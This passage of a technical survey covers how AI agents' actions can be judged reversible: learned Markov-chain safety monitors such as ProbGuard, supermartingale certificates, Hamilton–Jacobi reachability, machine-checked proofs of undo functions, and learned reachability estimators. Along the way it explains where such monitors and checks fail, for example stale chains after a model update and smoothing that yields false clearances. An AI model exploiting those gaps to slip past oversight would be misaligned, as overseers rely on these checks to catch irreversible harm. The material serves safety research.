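Wang and colleagues prove a PAC guarantee for the learned chain's probability of staying safe. For an error of 0.1 and a confidence of 95 percent, the household tasks would need between 530 and 100,000 recordings. The driving tasks would need between 185 and 1,016, but those figures are for a weaker guarantee without smoothing. The experiments used 30 recordings, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and present the results as a test of usefulness.

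More recordings would not solve this problem, because the proof assumes that the abstract states form a Markov chain, and merged states often don't. Suppose the state "file missing" covers two equally common situations. If there is a backup, the agent restores the file on its next step. If there isn't, it tries ten times and then stops. In 100 recordings, 50 moves lead from "missing" to "restored", 500 from "missing" back to "missing", and 50 from "missing" to "stopped". Even without smoothing, the chain gives a restoration probability of one half, which is correct at the start. After one failed attempt, the true probability is 0, but the chain still gives one half because the state is still "file missing". With more recordings, the program assigns higher confidence to this wrong answer.

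Wang and colleagues say that their guarantee doesn't cover a poor choice of predicates. An expert can fix the example by adding the predicate "a backup exists". For traffic rules such as stopping within ten seconds of a yellow light, Wang and colleagues add a countdown to the state, so the chain records when the light changed. Such fixes work for the parts of the history that the expert thought of. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, describes a language agent's state as including its task, memory and past tool calls, which is far more than a few predicates can hold.

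One can at least test the assumption. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a chain to half of an agent's recordings and compares its predictions with the other half. It also checks whether the last two states predict the next state better than the last one alone. They do in the file example, because a file that was missing twice in a row never comes back. The chains passed on all seven simulated agent frameworks, with errors of at most 0.053 in the predicted probability of success within a given number of steps. The method has not yet been tested on raw recordings from standard benchmarks for coding and customer-service agents, and the test could miss a dependence on events further back.

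The estimate also describes the agent as it was during the recordings. ProbGuard does not update its chain at runtime, so a new model version or a different system prompt can make the probabilities wrong. ProbGuard's own warnings can do the same, because they are meant to change the agent's behaviour and it learned the chain from an agent that had received no warnings.

### Will this agent restore the state, or could anyone?

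COOL-MC and ProbGuard leave out every action the agent doesn't take. Their chains can therefore show whether this agent will restore a state, but not whether someone else could. Because R_π never exceeds R₁, a high R_π from an exact chain proves that a way back exists. Gross and Spieker found that an agent playing the road-crossing game Freeway would return to its starting position after entering the road with probability 1, so that move is reversible. A low R_π doesn't prove that a move is irreversible, because the agent may not take a way back that exists. The same Freeway agent reaches the far side with probability 0.7, although the best policy does so with probability 1.

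A reversibility measure therefore needs R₁(x;y) itself, where x is the state after the action and y the state before it. For a model checker, that is the query

$$P_{\max}(\text{eventually } y \mid x)$$

on an MDP that contains every available action. Gross has Storm compute maxima of this kind as a standard for the written networks, with task goals as targets, on models of up to 16,496 states. On the collision board, the query would bring back the full model that exhausted Storm's memory, unless bounds from partial exploration are enough. The target also changes with every action, whereas a safety monitor can use one fixed set of unsafe states throughout.

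ProbGuard would need new data as well, because its recordings show only what the agent did. Someone would have to record the actions too, and deliberately try to undo them. The expert's rule about impossible transitions already contains judgements about what is irreversible, which is part of what an estimator should find out. Returning to the same abstract state also shows only that the predicates have their old values. For example, the stove may be off again after the soup has burnt.

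Smoothing causes trouble here too, because giving some probability to an unseen recovery can produce a false clearance, even though it is cautious to do the same for an unseen disaster. Suppose the recordings contain 30 steps from "file missing", none of which restores the file, and the rule permits two transitions, staying missing and being restored. The formula gives a restore a probability of 1/32 per step, so the chain eventually restores the file with probability 1.

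The chain is more useful if the fixed policy is a recovery routine instead of the agent's everyday behaviour. COOL-MC can then compute the probability that the routine, started just after an action, reaches the state before that action. If the model is right, this is a lower bound on R₁ and also the probability that the available routine works.

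## Certificates and machine-checked proofs

COOL-MC can compute how often a recovery routine succeeds, but it has to visit every state that the routine can reach. A robot arm can be in infinitely many positions, so no program can visit them all. A certificate removes the need to visit every state. It is a function that assigns a number to every state, and if the numbers satisfy a few inequalities, the chance of failure cannot exceed a known limit.

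### How a falling number limits the risk

Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, use certificates for reach-avoid tasks, in which a system under a fixed policy has to reach a target without first entering an unsafe state. Let ρ be the probability of success that one wants to prove, and let B = 1/(1 − ρ). A function C that is never negative is a certificate if it meets these conditions:

- At every starting state, C is at most 1.
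- At every unsafe state, C is at least B.
- At every state outside the target where C is below B, one step lowers C on average by at least some fixed amount ε > 0.

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value. A gambler's money is a supermartingale if the games favour the casino. A gambler who starts with 1 coin and can't borrow has at most a one in five chance of ever holding 5 coins, because a better chance would mean that the games favoured the gambler.

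The same argument works for C. Let T be the first step at which the system reaches the target or C reaches B. Until then C falls on average, so its expected value at T is at most its starting value. Count every case in which C reaches B as a failure. C is then at least B after a failure and at least 0 otherwise, so

$$B\cdot P(\text{failure}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[C(x_T)] \;\le\; C(x_0) \;\le\; 1$$

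and the probability of failure is at most 1/B, which is 1 − ρ. The system can't wander forever either. C starts at 1 or less, loses at least ε per step on average and never drops below 0, so T is at most 1/ε steps on average.

Suppose an agent has pushed a trolley out of place, and a recovery routine has to bring it back to within 1 metre of its dock. The floor is uneven, so each push moves the trolley 1 metre closer with probability 0.6 and 1 metre further away with probability 0.4. The trolley starts at most 2 metres from the dock, and a staircase begins 10 metres from the dock.

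One candidate is C(x) = x/2, where x is the distance in metres. C is at most 1 at the start and at least 5 on the stairs. A push changes the distance by −0.2 metres on average, so C falls by 0.1. All the conditions hold with B = 5, so the trolley reaches the stairs with probability at most 20 percent. The calculation covers every distance between 1 and 10 metres, including fractions, without listing them.

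The function C(x) = 1.4^(x−2) gives a tighter bound. It is also at most 1 at the start, and a push multiplies it on average by 0.6/1.4 + 0.4 × 1.4, or about 0.989. At the staircase it equals 1.4⁸, or about 14.8, so the risk is at most 1/14.8, or 6.8 percent. The exact risk from the worst starting distance is 1.3 percent. A weak bound may therefore be due to a poor certificate rather than a poor recovery routine.

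The two functions together also give a lower bound on discounted reachability. The first shows that the routine takes at most 1/0.1 = 10 pushes on average, and the second limits the risk to 6.8 percent. With γ_r at 0.99, the reachability of the dock area is at least 0.99¹⁰ − 0.068, or about 0.83.

### A learner and a verifier

Researchers can guess a suitable C for a trolley, but for a robot controlled by a neural network, they usually train a second neural network to serve as C. Lutz and colleagues describe the training loop. A learner adjusts the network until it meets the conditions at a random set of states. A verifier then divides the state space into small cells and tries to prove the conditions for every state in each cell.

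The verifier checks a cell by passing its whole range of inputs through the network at once. It computes lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer, and ends with a range for C. If C has to be at most 1 and the range for a cell is 0.7 to 0.9, the cell passes. If the range is 1.2 to 1.5, the cell violates the condition, and the verifier returns it to the learner as a counterexample. A range of 0.8 to 1.1 is inconclusive because the calculation overestimates the true range, so the verifier splits the cell and tries again. The loop ends when every cell passes or when time runs out, in which case nothing has been proved about the policy.

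Lutz and colleagues needed about 919 seconds on average to train and verify a certificate from scratch for a robot moving between rooms on a two-dimensional floor.

Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, build the verifier's calculation into training. They work in continuous time, where the expected fall per step becomes a negative expected rate of change. Their training loss adds up the worst possible violation in every cell, so a loss of zero is itself the proof. They split the cells with the largest violations and merge neighbours that pass easily. In three dimensions, their method needed 7,319 cells, while an earlier method ran out of memory after creating 434,186.

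The table gives results for the two methods on a family of simple random systems with different numbers of dimensions. The method that covers every state had to prove a success probability of 95 percent, while the other checked a million random states.

| Dimensions | Cells, every state | Time, every state | Time, samples | Share of states that may violate a condition, samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
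| 2 | 607 | 14 s | 92 s | 0.013% |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 min | 93 s | 0.013% |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 min | 31 s | 0.0056% |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 h | 31 s | 0.0056% |
| 10 | skipped | skipped | 94 s | 0.013% |

Going from four to five dimensions multiplied the proof time by 27. If a sixth dimension did the same, the proof would take more than a month. These systems were also chosen because they are easy to extend to more dimensions. For a model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft with only three state variables, training a controller and its certificate together took 23 hours and used 167,411 cells. The certificate proves that the aircraft gets safely from near-hover to forward flight with probability at least 95 percent, and it succeeded in every simulation.

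### What a million samples leave open

The sampling method starts from a trained network and readjusts only its last layer, so that the conditions hold at every sampled state. This step mattered, because without it at least one sample violated a condition in every test. Kong and colleagues prove that with confidence 1 − δ, the conditions then hold everywhere except on a share η of the state space, provided that the number of samples N satisfies

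$$N \ge \frac{2\,(\ln(1/\delta)+d)}{\eta}$$

where d is the number of adjustable weights in the last layer. The number of dimensions doesn't appear, which is why ten dimensions took no longer than two. The published figures imply that d was roughly 7 in some tests and 44 in others, so the last hidden layer had at most a few dozen neurons.

In a high-dimensional space, a region can span much of every variable's range and still fill a tiny share of the volume. In ten dimensions, a cube that covers 41 percent of each range fills only 0.013 percent of the volume. The conditions could fail throughout such a cube without contradicting the guarantee, and every route to the target might pass through it. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that their bound on the success probability holds only if the unverified region also meets the conditions. The 99.9994 percent they report in ten dimensions is therefore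 a weaker result than the 95 percent in five, which does not depend on this assumption.

It is also weaker than a PAC guarantee from statistical model checking, which limits the error in the success probability. Here the limit applies to the volume of the region where the certificate may be wrong.

### Value functions as certificates

Reinforcement learning already produces a value function, which estimates the discounted reward the agent will collect from each state onwards. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, May 2026) proves that this function can serve as a certificate if the reward is suitable.

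In the simplest case, a policy is certain to reach a target and then stays there. The agent gets a reward of 1 for every step in the target and 0 elsewhere. If V is the policy's value function and N the number of steps to the target, the certificate is

$$W(x) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - V(x) = \frac{1-\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{N}]}{1-\gamma}$$

The numerator on the right is the unreachability penalty for that target, calculated for the agent's own policy instead of the best one. It falls on average at every step because the reward in the target is one step closer and so is discounted by one fewer factor of γ.

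In one of their examples, a number x starts at 100, and each step halves it and adds noise between −0.1 and 0.1. The target is the range from −1 to 1. x always reaches the target in seven steps, because it is still above 1.3 after six and below 1 after seven. With γ at 0.99, W is 6.79 at the start, 5.85 after one step, and 0 in the target.

The theorem assumes that the policy never leaves a known set of states and reaches the target with probability 1 from each of them. It also assumes that a single limit on the average time to reach the target holds for all the states where W must fall by a fixed amount. Abate and colleagues extend the result to tasks such as repeatedly visiting two places while avoiding a third. A routine that succeeds 95 percent of the time doesn't meet these assumptions, although an ordinary reach-avoid certificate could cover it.

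The theorem was tested on a slippery 20 × 20 grid with eight tasks and two policies per task, using exactly computed value functions. The certificates were valid for all eight policies that were certain to succeed and failed for the other eight, whose probabilities of success were between 0.02 and 0.83.

A larger world would require approximating V with a neural network, which Abate and colleagues leave for future work. If the approximation passes the check at every state, the guarantee holds regardless of how the approximation was obtained. But passing may be hard. With γ at 0.99 and a target 100 steps away, E[γᴺ] is about 0.37 and has to rise by only 0.0037 on average in the next step. Errors of 0.002 in opposite directions at two neighbouring states are enough to hide this rise, so a learned reset value that looks accurate may still fail as a certificate.

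### The best policy against the worst disturbance

Each of these certificates applies to a single fixed policy. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability instead computes what the best controller could achieve, usually against the worst disturbances the model allows.

Suppose a cart rolls towards a ledge at speed v and its brakes can decelerate it at a rate of at most a. It can stop in time only if its distance from the ledge is at least v²/(2a). At 4 metres per second, with maximum braking of 2 metres per second squared, the point of no return is 4 metres from the ledge. If a wet floor might halve the braking, that distance becomes 8 metres. A cart 6 metres away can stop if the floor is dry, but no controller can guarantee a stop if the floor may be wet.

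For systems without such a neat formula, one can compute the boundary by working backwards from the target. Let ℓ(x) be the distance from state x to the target, with negative values inside it, and let f(x,u,d) be the next state under control u and disturbance d. Starting with V₀ = ℓ, the program repeats

$$V_{k+1}(x) = \min\Big\{\ell(x),\; \min_u \max_d V_k\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big\}$$

V_k(x) is at most 0 exactly when a controller can force the system into the target within k steps, whatever the disturbance does. As the time steps shrink, this calculation becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi differential equation, which gives the method its name.

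A positive value doesn't prove that an action is irreversible, because the disturbance may be harmless. To prove irreversibility, one replaces the maximum over d with a minimum, so that the disturbance helps the controller. If the value is still positive for every k, no policy can get back, whatever the disturbance does.

The usual program stores V on a grid. With 100 points per dimension, two dimensions need 10,000 entries and six need 10¹², which take up 4 terabytes at four bytes each. A drone's position, orientation and velocities make up 12 dimensions, which need 10²⁴ entries. The program interpolates values between grid points, so even a grid that fits in memory gives an approximation with no guarantee of accuracy unless someone also bounds the numerical error.

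Neural approximations replace the grid with a network trained to satisfy the equation at sampled states. This saves memory, but a sound answer again requires checking every state. One approach translates the network into an optimisation problem with both integer and continuous variables. Kong and colleagues note that this problem can grow quickly with the network's width and depth.

### What a certificate proves about reversibility

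A certificate can apply to reversibility if the policy is the recovery routine, the starting states are those the agent's action might lead to, and the target is the earlier state or a set of states accepted as equivalent. The certificate then proves that the routine restores the earlier state with probability at least ρ. This makes ρ a sound lower bound on R₁, and a shield that protects reversibility could use this bound directly.

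The target usually has to be a region of states. A robot arm subject to continuous noise has practically no chance of returning to exactly the same position, so the designer has to choose a tolerance. It also helps to use one target for many actions, because computing a new certificate for each earlier state could take hours every time. For example, the target might be "arm parked, all cups upright on the table". A certified return to this region puts the cups upright on the table again, but not necessarily in their original order.

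If the learner finds no certificate, the action may still be reversible. Proving the opposite takes a function that doesn't rise on average whatever the agent does. Suppose C is never negative, is at least B at the old state y, and satisfies

$$\sum_z p(z \mid x,a)\,C(z) \le C(x) \quad\text{for every state } x \text{ and every action } a$$

The casino argument then gives R₁(x;y) ≤ C(x)/B for every policy. The invariants that IC3 finds are a special case. Let C be 0 in every state where the box is in the corner and 1 in all others. No action moves the box out of the corner, so the inequality holds, and the chance of getting the box back is 0.

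### When the dynamics change

A certificate covers only the dynamics in the model. If someone spills water on the floor, C may no longer decrease in expectation where the floor is wet, in which case the proof fails.

Lutz and colleagues show how to save part of the guarantee if the change affects only a known region. Their method treats the whole region as unsafe. If m is the lowest value of C there, the casino argument limits the chance of entering it before reaching the target to 1/m. The new guarantee is

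$$\rho' = \min\left(\rho,\; 1-\frac{1}{m}\right)$$

and there is none if m is below 1. In their example, a certificate proves that a robot gets safely from one room to the next with probability at least 0.88. After a change in a nearby room, the guarantee drops to 0.70, whether the robot would now slip there, stop or hardly notice. Lutz and colleagues prove that this is the best guarantee the old certificate can give without further knowledge of the change.

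The calculation took about a thousandth of the time needed to train and verify a new certificate. The new certificates also gave weaker bounds on average, because training doesn't always find a good one. Refining the old certificate often gave a better bound than either method, but took longer than the calculation.

The guarantee for a journey through several rooms is the product of the guarantees for each stage. In one test, a spill reduced the guarantee for the planned route to zero. The program found a four-stage detour with guarantees of 0.88, 0.84, 0.75 and 0.62, which together guarantee only about a one in three chance of completing the whole trip. A recovery routine with many steps therefore needs a very strong certificate for each step.

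The method also depends on knowing where the change happened. This is reasonable when the change is a puddle that a camera can see. But when a web service updates its software, the agent's developers may not know which operations behave differently, so they can't rule out a change in any state. Retraining the recovery policy creates a similar problem, since the new policy may act differently everywhere.

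### Proving that undo works

Software is often easier to model than a wet floor, because its operations follow exact rules. If do(s) is the state after an operation and undo is the function meant to reverse it, the property to prove is

$$\text{undo}(\text{do}(s)) = s \quad\text{for every modelled state } s \text{ in which the operation is allowed}$$

Suppose an operation renames file A to B, and its undo renames B back to A. If a file called B already exists and the system overwrites it, the undo restores A but not the original B. An attempt to prove that the undo always restores the original state fails in this case, so the programmer has to forbid the operation when B exists or save a copy of B first.

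No undo can satisfy the equation if the operation takes two different states to the same state, because no function of that resulting state can recover both. For example, overwriting a report with a blank page gives the same blank page whatever the report contained. The remedy is to save a record r(s) before the operation and prove undo(do(s), r(s)) = s instead. This adds the assumption that the storage system will keep the record for as long as anyone may need it.

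Even a correct proof of this equation may not be enough when several people share the data. Suppose the agent changes one cell of a spreadsheet, a colleague then edits another, and the undo restores the saved copy of the whole sheet. The equation holds, but the undo has deleted the colleague's work. If g is the colleague's edit, the stronger property is

$$\text{undo}(g(\text{do}(s))) = g(s)$$

for every edit g that the undo is supposed to preserve. An undo that restores only the agent's cell satisfies it, provided that the colleague's edit doesn't touch or depend on that cell.

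A proof assistant can check such proofs. It is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. Users have to trust its small core, the kernel, but not the person or AI that wrote the proof.

### Claude's proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, writing such proofs took too much work to be practical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

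Claude turned 239 fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes, into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each theorem states that the test program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for any input under 64 megabytes. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so testing could not cover them all. The kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs, and the work took a few weeks.

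According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, and Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. Where Claude had to change the code first, the proof applies to the repaired version, not to older copies still in use.

Proofs like these would show that an undo function never crashes, which is useful because a crash halfway through could leave the data worse than before. They would not show that the function restores anything, since an undo function that does nothing also never crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic errors rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect, and an undo that silently restores last month's version of a file would be such an error.

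The same method could prove that an undo operation works. Because the theorems rule out failed assertions, a developer could write a test that performs an operation, undoes it, and asserts that the result equals the original. A proof for that test would establish undo(do(s)) = s for every state that the test can construct from an input of the permitted size. OpenNET reports that Claude has already gone beyond ruling out crashes in one case, by proving that the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib conforms to its published specification.

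The developer still has to choose what the assertion compares. If it compares the contents of files but not their access permissions, an undo that makes a private file public will pass. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing the specification and choosing the model. An AI that writes both the specification and the proof could prove a property that nobody wanted, and the kernel would accept the proof.

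The proofs for the 123 libraries also assume a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, with modelled Linux behaviour and a fixed amount of memory. Most servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers the behaviour of a complete x86 program running on Linux, so this gap is starting to close. However, a single-threaded model does not cover concurrent changes, such as a colleague editing the spreadsheet between the operation and its undo.

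A cloud provider could prove such properties of its own code, but its model would cover only its own servers. A proof that "unshare" restores a folder's old permissions would be correct even if someone had downloaded the files while the folder was shared and still had them on a laptop.

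## Learning reachability from experience

Certificates and proofs start from a model of the robot or the code. Often no such model exists, but a neural network can learn to estimate reachability from recordings of what an agent did and what happened next. The network may estimate R under the best policy, R_π under the policy that produced the recordings, or a quantity that tends to rise and fall with them. Its output can be a bound, a calibrated probability or only a ranking. If the probabilities are calibrated, the agent can undo nine in ten of the actions rated at 0.9. A ranking orders actions from easiest to hardest to undo, but its numbers have no fixed meaning.

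### A second policy that learns to go back

In Leave no Trace, from 2017, Eysenbach and colleagues reward the recovery policy for bringing the environment close to its usual starting conditions. To decide when this reset policy should veto an action, the program trains a network Q_reset(s,a), which predicts the discounted reward that the reset policy will collect if the agent takes action a in state s. The agent may take the action only if

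$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a) > Q_{\min}$$

Otherwise the agent skips it and the reset policy takes over at once.

If the reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, Q_reset is the probability that this reset policy succeeds, apart from discounting. An exact Q_reset would therefore be a lower bound on the reachability of the starting conditions. A network trained on samples can overestimate Q_reset, so its estimate is not guaranteed to be a lower bound.

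In the physics simulations, the reset policy instead earned between 0 and 1 at every step, depending on how close it was to the starting state. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total can approach 100, and Q_min was usually 10. A value just above 10 can mean that the policy will complete the reset after 229 steps. But an agent permanently stuck in a state that earns 0.2 per step has a value of 20, which also exceeds Q_min, even though the program counts the environment as reset only when the reward per step is above 0.7. With this kind of reward, Q_reset therefore provides only a ranking.

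The ranking was still useful in these early experiments. In a small gridworld, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78 percent, and the task took no longer to solve. A simulated arm learned to push a puck to a goal with half as many manual resets as an agent reset by hand after every attempt. A simulated cheetah running along a cliff needed about a tenth as many. The program normally trained 20 copies of Q_reset and blocked an action if any copy's estimate fell below the threshold. With a single copy, the arm never learned the task and still needed many resets, probably because one network's estimates are unreliable in unfamiliar states.

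The method raises a false alarm when a way back exists but the reset policy has not learned it. It can also allow actions it should block, as happened when agents became trapped in Shaik and Venkataraman's tests.

### Which state came first?

The method in *There Is No Turning Back*, from 2021, never tries to go back. It relies on the order of events. A vase is whole before it is in pieces, and hardly ever the other way round. The program takes two observations from the same recording, shuffles them, and trains a network to tell which came first. The exact answer to this question is the precedence probability

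$$\psi(s,s') = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\#(s\to s')]}{\mathbb{E}[\#(s\to s') + \#(s'\to s)]}$$

where #(s→s′) is the number of pairs of visits in which s comes before s′. For an action that leads from s to s′, the estimated reversibility is ψ(s′,s), the share of pairs in which the old state comes after the new one.

Suppose an agent visits the states A, B, A, B in a recording. A comes before B in three pairs, and B comes before A in one, so the estimated reversibility of the step from A to B is 1/4. If the agent keeps switching between the two states, the estimate approaches 1/2, so 1/2 represents a step that the agent always reverses. If the agent goes from A to B and never returns, the estimate is 0.

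Suppose a robot opens a drawer in 100 recordings and closes it again in only 2 of them. "Closed" comes before "open" in 100 pairs and after it in 2, so the estimated reversibility is 2/102, or about 0.02, and the precedence probability in the usual direction is about 0.98. In one of the paper's experiments, the program treated any step with a precedence probability above 0.9 as irreversible. That rule would classify opening the drawer as irreversible, even though anyone can close it.

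The paper proves that twice the estimated reversibility is an upper bound on the probability that the recorded policy returns. For the drawer, the bound is 0.04 and the true value is 0.02. This holds only for the robot in the recordings. An upper bound for all policies requires an agent that tries everything. If the recorded policy picks every action with probability at least ρ in every state, then

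$$\varphi_K(s,a) \le \frac{2\,\bar\varphi(s,a)}{\rho^K}$$

where φ_K is the best policy's chance of returning within K steps and φ̄ is the estimated reversibility. With four equally likely moves and K = 5, the estimate has to be below 1/2,048 before this bound drops below 1. The paper shows a push in Sokoban that takes at least 17 moves to undo. To rule out a way back of that length, the estimate would have to be below one in 34 billion, and no network trained on samples is that accurate. In practice, the network gives a ranking.

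A reversibility estimator trained on random behavior worked well on small tasks. In the Turf environment, a 10 × 10 board, stepping on grass ruins it. The researchers trained the estimator on recordings of a random walker, then blocked every action with an estimated reversibility below 0.2. In results averaged over 10 runs, a new agent learned to reach its goal along a stone path without stepping on the grass during training. In another test, a cart had to balance a pole for up to 50,000 steps. The estimator was trained only on random attempts, which lasted about 20 steps. With a well-chosen threshold, random actions filtered by the estimator kept the pole up seemingly without limit, while two standard trained agents managed at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps.

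For Sokoban, the estimator learned from 100,000 random recordings, and a penalty based on it helped an agent solve all 1,000 levels in the set. The training pairs were at most 15 steps apart, so an exact count over them would have missed any return that takes 17 moves. Longer windows, of up to 120 steps, worked no better. The network may have learned to recognise stuck boxes by their appearance, without needing examples of returns.

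The researchers warn that if an agent always visits one place before another, the environment will seem to require that order. They therefore rely on agents whose policies keep changing and stay partly random.

### One number for the passage of time

Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, used the same idea but gave each state a single number, h, which should rise as time passes. In one version, training maximises

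$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta - \lambda\Delta^2\big], \qquad \Delta = h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t)$$

The squared term keeps h from growing without limit. If a step goes in the same direction in every recording, the optimal rise in h is 1/(2λ). If a share p of the moves between two states goes one way and the rest go back, the optimal rise is (2p − 1)/(2λ), which is zero when both directions are equally common. For the drawer, p is 100/102, so opening it raises h 96 percent as much as breaking a vase does.

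On a 7 × 7 board with vases, h stayed level while a random walker moved, and h jumped by roughly the same amount each time a vase broke. So h reflected the number of broken vases, which the plain unreachability penalty can't do.

Rahaman and colleagues also describe several ways h can be misleading. If h were learned from recordings of someone repairing pottery, it would rise with every repair because the vases go from broken to whole, and a penalty on rises in h would discourage repairs. They used a random policy to avoid such cases, but such a policy explores little of a complicated environment. When they added a clock to the state, h also rose with the clock. In a frictionless world, where every motion is as likely forwards as backwards, h carried no information.

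Equal values of h don't prove that a path exists between two states. With two vases, "only the first is broken" and "only the second is broken" should have about the same h, but the agent can't get from one to the other. Differences in h can rank steps by how irreversible they looked in the recordings, but a difference of zero doesn't prove that an action can be undone.

### Taking the step back

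*Learning to Undo*, from October 2025, keeps a running average of how often the agent returns to an earlier state after an action. This average can become a calibrated probability only for the agent's own behaviour. The method penalises actions with a low average. If an action turns out much worse than expected, the program also rolls the agent back to the previous state.

The researchers tested the method on two small benchmarks, with 100,000 episodes for each version. In the first, an agent crosses a 4 × 12 grid along the edge of a cliff. In the second, a taxi with 500 possible states picks up a passenger and drops them off. The table shows averages per episode.

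| | Ordinary Q-learning | Reversibility penalty only | Rollback only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff: reward | −399.8 | −427.5 | −174.9 | −179.8 |
| Cliff: falls | 2.209 | 2.378 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Taxi: reward | −1,652.9 | −1,686.1 | −551.8 | −567.1 |
| Taxi: illegal actions | 110.2 | 111.8 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The full method removed more than 99 percent of the falls and illegal actions, but all of that reduction came from the rollback. On its own, the reversibility penalty made the agent slightly worse than ordinary Q-learning. The taxi also needed 111.5 rollbacks per episode, about the same as the number of illegal actions it took without rollback. This suggests that it kept making the same mistakes, which the program then undid.

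Neither benchmark is a good test of irreversibility. The agent loses 100 points for a fall, but it returns to the start, from which it can walk to any cell again. An illegal pick-up leaves the taxi and the passenger where they were.

The researchers acknowledge that a rollback needs some way to restore the previous state, which is easy in a simulated grid but can be hard in a real system. They also leave for future work deep function approximation, which uses neural networks when a world is too large for a table. An estimator adds little where a system can reliably restore any earlier state, so it is most needed for effects that no saved state covers.

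### Distances that depend on direction

The estimates so far apply to one target or to single steps. A goal-conditioned value function takes both a state and a goal as input, so one network can estimate the reachability of any state from any other. Every state that the agent reached later in a recording can serve as a goal, so a single recording provides many training examples. Researchers often write the result as a distance,

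$$d(x,y) = -\ln R(x;y), \qquad R(x;y) = e^{-d(x,y)}$$

In a deterministic world with γ_r = 0.99, every step adds about 0.01 to the distance, and a state that no policy can reach is infinitely far away.

Some networks turn each state into a list of numbers and use the straight-line distance between two lists, which is the same in both directions. But breaking a vase takes one step, while mending it may be impossible. A symmetric distance has to use the same number for both. If that number is small, the estimator treats the break as easy to undo, and if it is large, the estimator treats breaking the vase as nearly impossible. Rahaman and colleagues point out the same limitation in an earlier network that predicted whether two states were within a few steps of each other, regardless of direction.

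A quasimetric is a distance that doesn't have to be symmetric. It is never negative, it is zero from a state to itself, and it obeys the triangle inequality

$$d(x,z) \le d(x,y) + d(y,z)$$

Reachability obeys this rule because going through y is one way of getting from x to z. A network can enforce it by counting differences in one direction only. In the simplest case, each state gets one number f, and

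$$d(x,y) = \max\big(0,\; f(x)-f(y)\big)$$

If f is 0 for the whole vase and 10 for the broken one, the distance is 0 for breaking the vase and 10 for mending it. A distance of 10 corresponds to a reachability of 0.00005. Real networks combine many such numbers. Because their outputs are finite, they can represent an impossible return only as a very long one.

The triangle inequality lets a network combine recordings. If one recording leads from A to B and another from B to C, the distance from A to C can be at most the sum of those two distances, even if no recording contains the whole route. This helps find ways to undo an action that nobody has fully undone. But mistakes spread the same way. If the network places the broken vase close to the whole one, mending the vase also appears easy from every state in which the agent can break it.

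The meaning of the distance depends on how the network learns it. *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning* (2025) summarises one approach, quasimetric reinforcement learning. Each observed step gets a distance of 1, and training pushes all other pairs of states as far apart as possible. In a deterministic world small enough to store every distance in a table, this gives the length of the shortest route along recorded steps, which corresponds to a lower bound on reachability. If the data contains no step back, the earlier state will look far away, so the typical error is to make an action look harder to reverse than it is. The bound fails in a random world, because a step that succeeded by luck also gets a distance of 1.

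Contrastive methods train a network to pick, from a set of state–action pairs, the one that led to a given later state in the recordings. With enough data, the network's scores show how likely the recorded policy was to reach each state. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* that these scores give the distance under the policy that produced the data, not the best one. If the robot in the recordings rarely closed drawers, a closed drawer will again look almost unreachable.

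Their method, Temporal Metric Distillation, starts from the contrastive distance and adds two constraints. The distance after an action has to agree with the average reachability over its possible outcomes, which takes care of chance. And the distance from a state s to "being in s and having chosen action a" has to be zero, because an agent can choose any action for free. Together with the triangle inequality, this gives

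$$d(s,g) \le d\big((s,a),g\big) \quad\text{for every action } a$$

so a single good action brings the goal close, even if the recorded policy seldom took it.

Myers and colleagues prove that the exact version of this calculation converges to the best policy's distance if the recordings cover every state and action. The calculation starts from distances that are too long and only shortens them, so the corresponding reachability would be a lower bound on the true value at every stage. A neural network satisfies the constraints only approximately, so the lower bound is no longer guaranteed.

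The table shows how often, in percent, agents reached their goals in some of the tests. The teleporters move the agent at random. In the tasks marked "stitched", the recordings contain only pieces of the route.

| Task | Temporal Metric Distillation | Contrastive | Quasimetric | Ordinary value learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, teleporters | 49.6 | 19.5 | 2.3 | 32.0 |
| Point, teleporters, stitched | 29.3 | 4.1 | 8.6 | 44.4 |
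| Ant, teleporters, stitched, camera images | 38.5 | 31.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Ant, giant maze, camera images | 40.1 | 47.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Humanoid, giant maze, stitched | 6.3 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.7 |

The combined method did much better than the purely quasimetric one on tasks involving randomness or images, although it was not always the best. It still failed more than 90% of the time in the giant humanoid maze.

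### Longer routes

Long routes are difficult because training usually compares each state only with the next one, and small errors add up along the way. Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, compare each state with a waypoint w that the agent reached k steps later in the same recording:

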